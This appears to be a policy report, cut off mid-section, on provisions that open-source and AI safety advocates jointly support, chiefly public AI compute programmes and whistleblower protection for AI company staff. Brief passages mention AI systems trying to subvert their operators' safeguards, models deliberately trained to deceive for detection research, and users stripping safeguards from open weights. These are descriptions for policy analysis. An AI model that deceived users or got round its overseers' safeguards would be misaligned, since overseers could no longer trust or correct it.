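# Policy provisions supported by both open-source and AI safety advocates

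## Who the two camps are and what divides them

Open-source advocates and AI safety advocates are two loose groups of organisations that try to influence how governments regulate AI. Open-source advocates defend the free release of AI models and code. AI safety advocates work mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as its use in making biological weapons or the loss of human control over it. Since about 2023, the two groups have opposed each other, mainly in the United States, over whether the law should restrict the release of powerful models and whether developers should be liable for what other people do with them. They have asked legislators for much the same thing on a handful of other measures.

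### Open, closed and frontier models

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the usual definitions of open and closed models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay private, and users can reach it only through an interface that the developer controls.

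"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights." Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that also include the training data and code, so that outsiders can replicate the model as well as run it. Few releases meet that standard. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none included the account of training data that it requires. Most of what open-source advocates defend in legislatures is therefore open weights, and a rule that exempts "open source" models may exempt almost none.

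A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually define it by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and a common threshold is 10^26. A specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold. A cluster of 25,000 such chips would need about four months and, at two dollars per chip-hour, would cost roughly $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. MacKenzie writes in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that only a handful of major technology companies can afford the computing power, datasets and other tools that AI research now requires.

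Running a finished model costs far less than training one. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), a model with 816 billion parameters runs on two Apple desktop computers. A few firms therefore decide whether a powerful model exists, but once one of them publishes the weights, a small laboratory or a determined hobbyist can run it on their own computers.

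### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a composite index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The real gap could be larger, because Raschka could compare only public models and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

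Other measures show a similar lag, though a somewhat longer one in hacking, where the danger is most obvious. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. In hacking, AISI found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

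Because open models trail closed ones by only three to seven months, a capability that worries legislators in a closed model will probably be downloadable before most bills on the subject could become law. An American rule on releases would also bind the developers of the weaker open models but not the developer of the strongest one, which is Chinese.

### Open-source advocates

The non-profits have the least to gain commercially. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, introduced the September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report by tracing the organisation's origins to a single firm's attempt to control how people reached the web. He sees the same thing happening again with AI, "one layer up". EleutherAI grew from a group of volunteers on a chat server into a non-profit research laboratory. Lambert uses its Pythia models as an example of open source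 in the full sense, with data and code included.

Hugging Face is a company, though advocates and legislators often encounter it alongside non-profits. Developers post model weights on its website for others to download, so it benefits as more models become open. It also builds its own fully open models.

In August 2024, all three organisations wrote to the legislator who wrote SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier-model safety, in a letter that Mozilla (2024) published. They called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and objected to particular duties, above all the duty to give assurances about what strangers might do with a model. They pointed out that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also asked for a broader legal definition of open source, to cover models released with some restrictions on use.

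Firms with a commercial stake in open models need separate treatment, and Meta is the clearest case. It built its reputation among developers by releasing the weights of its Llama models, later turned to closed models, and returned to open releases in 2026. In August, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay against the concentration of advanced AI in a few hands, and Meta released a small model under a permissive licence (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In October, Meta released the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026), but under its own licence, which has limited commercial terms. ABC News also noted that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whatever Zuckerberg believes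 about power, this gives Meta an obvious reason to give away what its rivals sell.

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and cheap, modifiable models lower costs for the companies it funds. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, describes itself in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* as a community of researchers, developers and organisational leaders supporting open innovation. Universities also belong to it, but its positions are still likely to suit its corporate members.

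Signatures are a poor guide to who belongs in the open-source camp. On 24 July 2026, twenty-five organisations, including Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter with a longer list. The longer list includes EleutherAI, but also Google and OpenAI, whose business depends on closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI publishes an open model itself and may see no contradiction, but its signature shows little beyond support for this letter.

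### AI safety advocates

The safety camp is smaller and more varied in method. Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigned against biased algorithms, and later made frontier AI a main concern. The Secure AI Project works on legislation, mostly in the states. Both sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. In California, a bill's sponsors include outside organisations that help draft it and campaign for it.

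The Future of Life Institute is older than the Secure AI Project and asks for more. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. An open-source organisation willing to work with the Secure AI Project on a reporting rule might refuse to appear alongside the Future of Life Institute.

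The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, went further towards the measure open-source advocates fear most. Its 2024 model bill would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a government permit. In May 2025 its director told supporters it would have to close within weeks without new donors, so its statements are best read as evidence about the debate up to then.

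Redwood Research is a non-profit laboratory that hardly lobbies. It studies how to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to subvert their operators' safeguards. Groups like it lend technical authority to the AI safety camp. They also share a practical interest with open-source advocates, because researchers can examine and alter open-weight models in ways they can't with closed ones.

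### Organisations that are hard to place

Anthropic develops closed frontier models and talks about their dangers more than its competitors do. It is the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It has also backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator, modelled on the American aviation authority, that would screen advanced models before release. These positions resemble the safety camp's, but Anthropic also sells access to the models that open weights would undercut, and critics have accused it of wanting a ban for that reason.

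Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the company's critics in a post on its website on 27 July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. This position is more moderate than the critics' accusation suggests, but it still makes common ground difficult to find because a mandatory test that a model can fail before release works much like a licence. This report treats Anthropic as a company with safety commitments and a commercial stake, and does not count its support as that of the safety camp.

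Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes itself as a non-profit that does public-interest policy advocacy on emerging technologies. It campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI as well as more ordinary technology policy, and its arguments for public computing power resemble Mozilla's. Its president, Brad Carson, praised the CREATE AI Act, a bill on public computing power, for giving research tools to students, researchers and entrepreneurs and for democratising the technology, but he did not mention severe harm.

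The Center for Democracy and Technology and Public Knowledge are digital-rights groups. The Center works on privacy, free expression and surveillance, and Public Knowledge works on competition, copyright and access to communications. Openness appeals to both because it weakens gatekeepers, and both want AI companies to be accountable to the public. Catastrophic risk is a small part of their work. They make good partners for either camp, so it would be a mistake to assign them to one. If Public Knowledge were counted as a safety group, a letter it signed with Mozilla would seem to show agreement between the camps even if no safety organisation had signed it.

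### The dispute over released weights

The two camps agree on the central fact in the dispute but draw opposite conclusions from it. The July letter says that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", and Amodei wrote nearly the same thing.

The safety camp thinks the permanence of an open release changes which precautions are reasonable. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers, add safeguards or withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer can do none of these things, and users can train away the built-in safeguards. Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the safety non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next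 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The result concerns one model, and refusals are only one layer of protection, but the developer of a closed model could fix such a fault for every user at once.

The argument is stronger for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence against a pandemic takes years even when it goes well. If attack is that much faster, giving both sides the same tool favours the attacker, and a single mistake can't be undone.

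The open-source camp answers that closed models are also risky, and that outsiders cannot inspect them. The July signatories argued that closed systems can be breached, misused or fail without anyone outside noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Independent researchers who have a model's weights can look for flaws, publish them and build protections. Defenders of computer networks need models as good as those their attackers use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

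The other main argument for open weights is competition. If only a few companies control advanced AI, everybody else depends on their prices, rules and judgement. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, in which incumbents use safety rules to keep competitors out. A rule can have that effect without mentioning open models. The AI Alliance objected to a duty in SB 1047 to be able to shut down a model and all its derivatives, because a developer cannot do this once others have downloaded the weights. That loss of control is also the safety camp's main premise, but here it is a reason why the duty would amount to a ban on open weights.

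Some of the disagreement is empirical. Amodei doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers and wants pre-release testing to settle the question. The answer may well differ between hacking and biology. The narrow capability gap gives each camp an argument. It weakens the case for restricting American releases, since a comparable Chinese model is likely to be available anyway, but it also leaves defenders only a few months to prepare with closed models before attackers can download something similar.

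The rest of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. The July signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", so release would go ahead until someone shows damage. Safety advocates want the evidence before release, because afterwards it is too late to be useful. More data on hacking or viruses would narrow this disagreement but not end it.

### Four provisions outside the dispute

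Four kinds of provision are largely separate from that argument. Public compute programmes offer researchers, students and small firms computing power that government pays for or organises, as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has done in pilot form since 2024. Whistleblower protection stops AI companies from punishing staff who report dangers or broken rules. A safe harbour assures outside researchers that they will not lose their accounts or be sued for testing a model in good faith. Regulation without licensing gives the largest developers duties such as publishing safety plans, but does not require government permission to train or release a model. The two camps agree only partly on this last kind.

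Both camps can support the same provision through parallel or joint advocacy. In parallel advocacy, organisations from each camp endorse the provision in separate documents. For example, in their letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face applauded the proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, while asking for fundamental changes to the rest of the bill. In joint advocacy, organisations from both camps sign, sponsor or draft the same document or campaign. For each of the four provisions, the question is how often agreement led to joint advocacy.

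## Designing a public computing programme for AI research

The argument for public compute is that most researchers can't afford the machines they need. In early 2024, Meta was planning to acquire 350,000 of the specialised chips used for AI, while Stanford University's natural language processing group had 68. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became the state's transparency law, takes both figures from the Washington Post. Even if each of Stanford's chips sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all 68 for about 116 years. Companies therefore build most of the models that other people study, and they produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, according to the Stanford index cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

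### What each camp wants it for

Open-source advocates want people outside the large firms to be able to build and study models. A fully open model, released with its data and code, needs the same chips as a closed one, and a non-profit laboratory has no product revenue to pay for them. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face could therefore praise SB 1047's proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, in the same letter that asked for much of the bill to be rewritten.

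The Economic Security Project, a campaign group that belongs to neither camp, has made the competition argument at greater length. Its Californian affiliate sponsored SB 53 alongside Encode and the Secure AI Project. In *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), the Economic Security Project complains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the computing power for advanced AI, and hopes that a public option will "dilute this concentrated market".

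Safety advocates want independent testing and safety research. A laboratory such as Redwood Research has to run and modify capable models many times to test whether a safeguard works. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told colleagues that CalCompute "will conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced only passages about whistleblowers from the sponsors' letter. The two groups may have seen computing more as a welcome addition than as a reason to campaign.

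Wiener and the Economic Security Project described rather different programmes. Wiener had safety research in mind, while the group expected the users to include start-ups and entrepreneurs. One cluster can serve all of them until it is full. After that, someone has to rank the applications, and the wording of the provision determines who does so.

### NAIRR since 2023

The federal programme began as a recommendation from the National Security Commission on AI. A task force published its plan for the programme in 2023, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman confirmed that the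 pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

NSF says that by September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. That month the agency gave it a permanent administration. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a $35 million award over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. The operations centre will build a national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computing time, train users and move the pilot's functions into a lasting service. Its budget of $7 million a year is for connecting researchers with computers owned by others. Bruch presents this as a strategy to "integrate leading existing capabilities rather than build isolated infrastructure".

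NAIRR has no statute of its own. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in July 2023, would give it one. A Senate committee approved a version in the last Congress, but it went no further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the current House bill in March 2025, and four senators introduced a Senate version in April 2026. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved the House bill 29 to 0, with an amendment to make NAIRR's resources interoperable.

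The vote is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists nine other AI and data-centre bills at the same session, and none received more than one vote against. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no floor vote by early September. The bill will expire unless both chambers pass it by the end of December, as MeriTalk noted when the senators introduced their version.

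A statute would still be useful now that NSF has set up the centre, because an agency can close a programme it started on its own authority. The pilot has already continued past the end of the order that created it. The bill would also write NAIRR's purposes into law, including testing AI systems, which a future NSF director might otherwise drop.

### CalCompute without an appropriation

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides for a consortium to write a plan for a computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium cannot begin until the Legislature appropriates money for it. The Economic Security Project overstated the law's effect when the governor signed it in September 2025, announcing that it "creates CalCompute" and that California now had an investment in computing power.

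The consortium would have 14 unpaid members. The head of the state's Government Operations Agency would appoint eight, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly would choose three from labour organisations, and a Senate committee would choose three from public-interest groups such as consumer advocates. Neither open-source developers nor safety researchers would have a reserved seat, though either could be appointed as technical experts.

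The consortium's report would cover the cost of building and running CalCompute, possible sources of funding, how to govern it and how to choose its users. The members must make "reasonable efforts" to place the cluster within the University of California. This makes practical sense because the university already runs the San Diego centre that will operate NAIRR. The law also lets the university accept private donations for the cluster if it hosts it. The report is due by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves.

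CalCompute does not appear to have received the money. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still nominating candidates and lobbying for an appropriation. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026), published in August, lists nothing for CalCompute under either the agency or the university. In September legislators passed amendments to the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) that set one of the agency's items at $17 million, all of which goes to six grants for other purposes.

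A budget line that these documents don't itemise could include a small sum, but nothing else suggests that work has begun. In August, the official register's entry for the plan, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, had no filing date. Without money there is no consortium, and a report is not realistically possible in the four weeks left before the deadline. The agency would not break the law by missing it, because the deadline takes effect only with an appropriation.

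That condition let legislators vote for CalCompute without committing any money, which presumably helped it pass, but it also let them do nothing afterwards. The planning costs very little, since it consists of fourteen unpaid people writing a report. A drafter who wanted the plan could let that work start at once, within an existing agency budget, and apply the condition only to the cluster.

### What $30 million buys

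Senator Heinrich put $30 million for NAIRR into an appropriations bill for the 2025 fiscal year. That is a large sum for a research grant but tiny by the AI industry's standards.

A chip running at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, or 22% of the run. Meta's planned fleet of 350,000 chips would supply 15 million chip-hours in less than two days.

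Those assumptions suit Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that reaches about 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% of its theoretical peak. The later B200 has a little more than twice the peak speed, so at the same efficiency it would need about 31 million chip-hours for the run. If it rents for $4 an hour, $30 million pays for 24% of the run, close to the share under the earlier assumptions. The B200 makes the run cheaper only if its price stays below about $4.50 an hour. A drafter who updates the speed without the price will therefore overstate how much computing a budget can buy.

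Dividing 15 million chip-hours equally among 800 projects, roughly the number in the pilot, would give each one 18,750 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for 98 days. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of a word). The largest model in EleutherAI's Pythia series has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by this rule its training would take 2.2 × 10^22 operations, or 15,000 chip-hours. An average grant would cover one such run, with little left for failed attempts.

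A budget of $30 million can support hundreds of studies that train small models from scratch or modify larger open-weight ones, but it can't produce a public rival to the leading closed models, even if one team gets all the money. Staff, storage and data would also take part of the budget, leaving less for computing.

Larger programmes could do somewhat more. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs, which would buy 50 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. New York's Empire AI, which works through a consortium of universities, is a $400 million initiative, according to Natalie Foster, the president of the Economic Security Project, in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. If Empire AI spent everything on chip time, it could afford nearly three runs of 10^26 operations, but it would have nothing left for the ordinary research that the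 universities joined to do.

### Who may use it

The U.S. House bill *H.R. 2385* (2025) is the clearest model for a drafter. In June the committee adopted a substitute that it described as making conforming and technical changes, so the original text remains a fair guide to the design.

The bill would open NAIRR to researchers, teachers and students based in the United States who belong to an eligible institution. Universities, non-profits, federal agencies and federally funded research centres qualify. A small business qualifies only if it has already received federal funding. The bill excludes anyone who works for the government of a country on a statutory list, which includes China and Russia.

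Limiting access to institutions makes it easier to check who the users are and directs scarce computing time to people who are unlikely to have their own machines. It also excludes some of the people open-source advocates care about most. EleutherAI would qualify today as a non-profit, but when it was a group of volunteers on a chat server, its members would have needed a university or some other eligible employer. A start-up without a federal grant would also be excluded, although Foster wants public compute to serve entrepreneurs who are currently priced out of the market.

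Safety advocates have less reason to object to narrow eligibility, since their laboratories are mostly non-profits and they would want to know who is using a large cluster. A sponsor rule could satisfy both camps by having independent developers apply through an eligible institution that vouches for them and their projects. The bill would allow this, because NSF and the White House science office could add categories of user without further approval from Congress.

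### Owning machines or renting time

SB 53 requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform". The House bill would have NAIRR combine public machines with time on commercial clouds, and the NAIRR pilot already works with private suppliers.

Renting gets researchers started quickly and leaves the supplier to replace old chips, but it can be more expensive over several years. A chip that rents for $2 an hour costs $17,520 for a year of continuous use. Buying is cheaper if researchers keep the chip busy and if the chip and its share of the building, electricity and staff cost less than that per year of its life. If the chip sits idle half the time, each useful hour costs twice as much.

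California's public colleges now face this choice. According to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026), the community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. They say it would be a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", but this is their own estimate, made in a request for funding. The University of California is considering something similar but has not formally proposed it, and in the same week it announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT.

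Klosowski suggests pooling the computers that universities already have. Each university would lend its idle machines, give its own researchers priority, and refuse kinds of work it didn't want. This is cheap and could start soon. It suits small tests of existing models better than long training runs, which can't stop whenever the owner needs the machine back.

Ownership matters to open-source advocates not only because of price, but also because a public programme that rents all its computers still depends on the few companies it was meant to offset. Safety researchers also have reason to prefer a public machine, because they may not want to test a model on a cloud company's computers if that company or its business partner made the model.

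### Who pays

The two versions of the CREATE AI Act reportedly differ most over funding. MeriTalk reports that the House version would draw on donations from industry and federal agencies instead of new appropriations. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) gives a more cautious account, in which a new section allows NAIRR to accept donations and the sponsors hope this will spare Congress a massive new expense.

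The House text still assumes some public money. It makes NAIRR's resources "subject to the availability of appropriations" and requires a free tier of access that depends partly on appropriated funds. Heavier users could pay fees that cover costs. Passing either version would leave the funding decision to the committees that write the annual spending bills, so the Act's supporters would have to lobby those committees next.

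Donations are attractive because the companies own far more computing power than NSF could buy, but they fit poorly with the programme's purpose. Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of the Senate bill, argues in the announcement from Senator Martin Heinrich's office that NAIRR would keep a few big companies from setting the direction of AI research by themselves. If those companies supply the machines, they choose the hardware, the accompanying software and when the donation ends. Researchers who need a developer's credits to test its model also have a reason to be less critical of it.

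Open-source and AI safety advocates should want much the same safeguards on donations. Donors should have no say over which projects receive their gifts, and no single donor should provide so much that the programme would fail without it. The public also needs to know who gave what. The House text would require NAIRR to report only the *categories* of its sources, though adding names would take just a few words.

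### Who allocates the time

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 2385* (2025), the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would chair NAIRR's steering subcommittee. A small office inside NSF would oversee the programme and select a non-governmental operator through open competition. The operator would run the portal and draw up policies, with advice from committees that include companies, academics and public-interest groups. NSF would review the operator's performance every year and could replace it.

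This keeps day-to-day choices away from politicians, but the White House would still have overall influence. An administration hostile to safety research, or to open models, could change the programme's priorities without changing the law. For CalCompute, SB 53 leaves the method of choosing users and projects to the consortium's recommendations, so supporters don't yet know who will get access or for what work.

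The House text would give projects on privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness "a significant percentage" of the computing time each year, and priority whenever demand exceeded supply. Demand is likely to exceed supply all the time, so the priority rule could shape the whole programme.

It could also mean very little, because the bill doesn't specify the percentage and the protected list ends with any other topic that shows a project to be in the public interest. Almost any applicant could make that case. Safety advocates might ask for a fixed share, say a fifth, for testing and safety research. On the $30 million budget, that would be 3 million chip-hours. Open-source advocates could then reasonably ask for a share for building open models. If both groups secure reserved shares, biologists, climate scientists and everyone else would have to compete for the rest,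 and universities may lose interest in a bill they have backed until now.

### Safety review of projects

The House bill would require the operator to set up a review process for applications and a way to audit the research afterwards. Both would cover privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness. The bill does not specify how strict the reviews and audits should be.

The dispute over released weights could return here. Safety advocates would not want public money to fund a model that makes a dangerous virus easier to design. Open-source advocates have spent years resisting rules that require an official to approve a model first, and a review panel with wide discretion could look like a smaller version of a licence. Unlike a developer refused a licence, one who fails the review can still train the model elsewhere, though that may not help a student with no other source of chips.

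Subject matter is a better trigger for review than size in a programme like this. The average grant in the earlier example provides 2.7 × 10^22 operations, about 1/3,700 of the threshold for a frontier model. If review depended on the amount of computation, nearly every project would escape it, including a small one that trained a model on dangerous pathogens. Under a review based on subject matter, most applicants could fill in a short declaration, while experts would look closely at work on pathogens, offensive hacking or removing a model's safeguards.

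Safety researchers also remove safeguards, to learn how easily an attacker could do it. Reviewers therefore need the power to approve risky work under conditions, such as a secure environment, as well as the power to refuse it. The House text would allow stricter tiers of security and access control where the risk is greater. A time limit on decisions and a right of appeal would partly reassure open-source advocates that the review won't be used to quietly block projects.

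### Open release of results

Under the House bill, NAIRR would offer an open-source software environment and a commons for sharing data, code and models. The bill's provisions on resources and access do not require users to put their trained models in the commons. They also provide for "structured access" to AI models through a programming interface, which usually leaves the weights with the developer. This is enough for many tests of a model's behaviour, but not for examining its internal workings. Open-source advocates and many safety researchers both want access to the weights for that work.

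Open-source and AI safety advocates are less likely to agree about what users should publish. The argument for compulsory release is that the public has already paid for the work, others can check it and build on it, and a small budget goes further if nobody has to train the same model twice. But requiring every user to publish would also create problems well outside the safety camp. A small firm that hopes to sell its model might stay away. So might hospitals, which, as Klosowski points out, have good reasons to keep patient records inside their own systems.

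Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive its users so that they can test methods of detecting the deception, or measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. In these cases, publishing the methods and findings may be useful even when publishing the weights would be reckless.

Open release by default, with exceptions, is probably the best available compromise. Users would publish their findings and code within a fixed period and their weights too, unless the reviewers had agreed otherwise when they approved the project. Researchers would then know the terms before they begin. The camps would still argue over the burden of proof, as they do over release in general. Open-source advocates would want the reviewers to show a specific danger, and safety advocates would want applicants in sensitive fields to show that release was safe.

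### Cost, subsidy, scale and speed

Thirty million dollars is a small sum in federal terms, equal to 0.6% of the $5 billion initiative reported in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026). The more serious concern is that the spending never ends, because a programme that buys chips has to keep replacing them. Free open-weight models also weaken the case for a public programme, because researchers can now download models that would once have been far beyond their budget. They still need chips to retrain these models or run thousands of tests, but a programme built around existing models can be much smaller than one designed to train its own.

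Critics of corporate power may object that the money will end up with the companies that already dominate, and they could be right. The supporters listed by Heinrich's office include the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, two trade associations whose members stand to sell to the programme or influence it through gifts. If the state owns the machines, it avoids paying the cloud companies' margins, but it still has to buy chips from a supplier. Competitive tenders would help, and so would the June amendment on interoperability if it lets researchers move their work between suppliers without rewriting it.

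The objection about scale is right if the aim is to compete at the frontier. A programme that can't afford a quarter of one large training run will not challenge OpenAI or Google, and supporters who promise that it will risk disappointing people. The comparison with the frontier matters much less for testing and small experiments. Eight more chips for three months would make a noticeable difference to Stanford's group, which has 68.

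Some people who worry about advanced AI fear that public compute will speed up the technology they want to slow down. Its supporters do promote it as a way to speed up AI development. Senator Todd Young argues that the Act would help the US stay ahead of China, and Brad Carson of ARI, in a statement quoted by MacKenzie, says that bringing more Americans into the field "accelerates innovation". The public funding is too small to add much directly to what AI companies spend. The indirect effect could be larger because the programme would train people, and nearly 70% of those with AI doctorates go to work in private industry, according to the article that the Californian committee cited. If a share of the compute were reserved for safety research, at least some of them would have spent their training testing models and looking for ways to make them safe.

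## Writing whistleblower protection for AI company staff

Whistleblower protection requires no chips and very little public money. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, call such laws minimally burdensome because a company can comply by not retaliating against staff who report wrongdoing or danger. The laws don't delay a release or prescribe a safety practice, so they avoid most of the disputes between open-source and AI safety advocates.

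### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal acts. Bullock and Arnold consider California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of law. In older industries this covers many reports of danger, because a serious hazard usually breaks some rule. But the sponsors of SB 53 told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the AI industry is nearly unregulated, so dangerous behaviour might be legal and a report of it unprotected.

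Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose internal tests show that its new model can be manipulated into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that applies after a disaster, but an employee who quietly tells a government agency beforehand can't be sure that the company has done anything illegal, and may have no legal claim if it fires them.

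Contracts can also silence staff. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that signatories could not even reveal that they had signed, the San Francisco Public Press reported. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but its promise did not bind other companies.

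In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Legislators have since taken up parts of the first two requests, but none of the Californian or federal texts compared below protects someone who goes to the press.

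### Five texts compared

SB 1047 passed the Californian legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. By the time it became law that September, legislators had added transparency duties and rewritten the whistleblower clause. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models signed in December 2025, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing labour law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An earlier version had its own whistleblower clause for employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation.

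| Text | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Breaches of the bill, or a risk of serious harm | State Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| SB 53, March 2025 | Employees; early drafts reportedly included contractors, officers and board members | A "critical risk" of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or over $1 billion in damage; false statements about managing such a risk | State Attorney General, federal authorities, or colleagues able to investigate |
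| SB 53 as enacted | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 people, or over $1 billion); breaches of the transparency law | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues able to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues able to act |
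| New York labour law, under the RAISE Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors or public bodies |

### Who is covered

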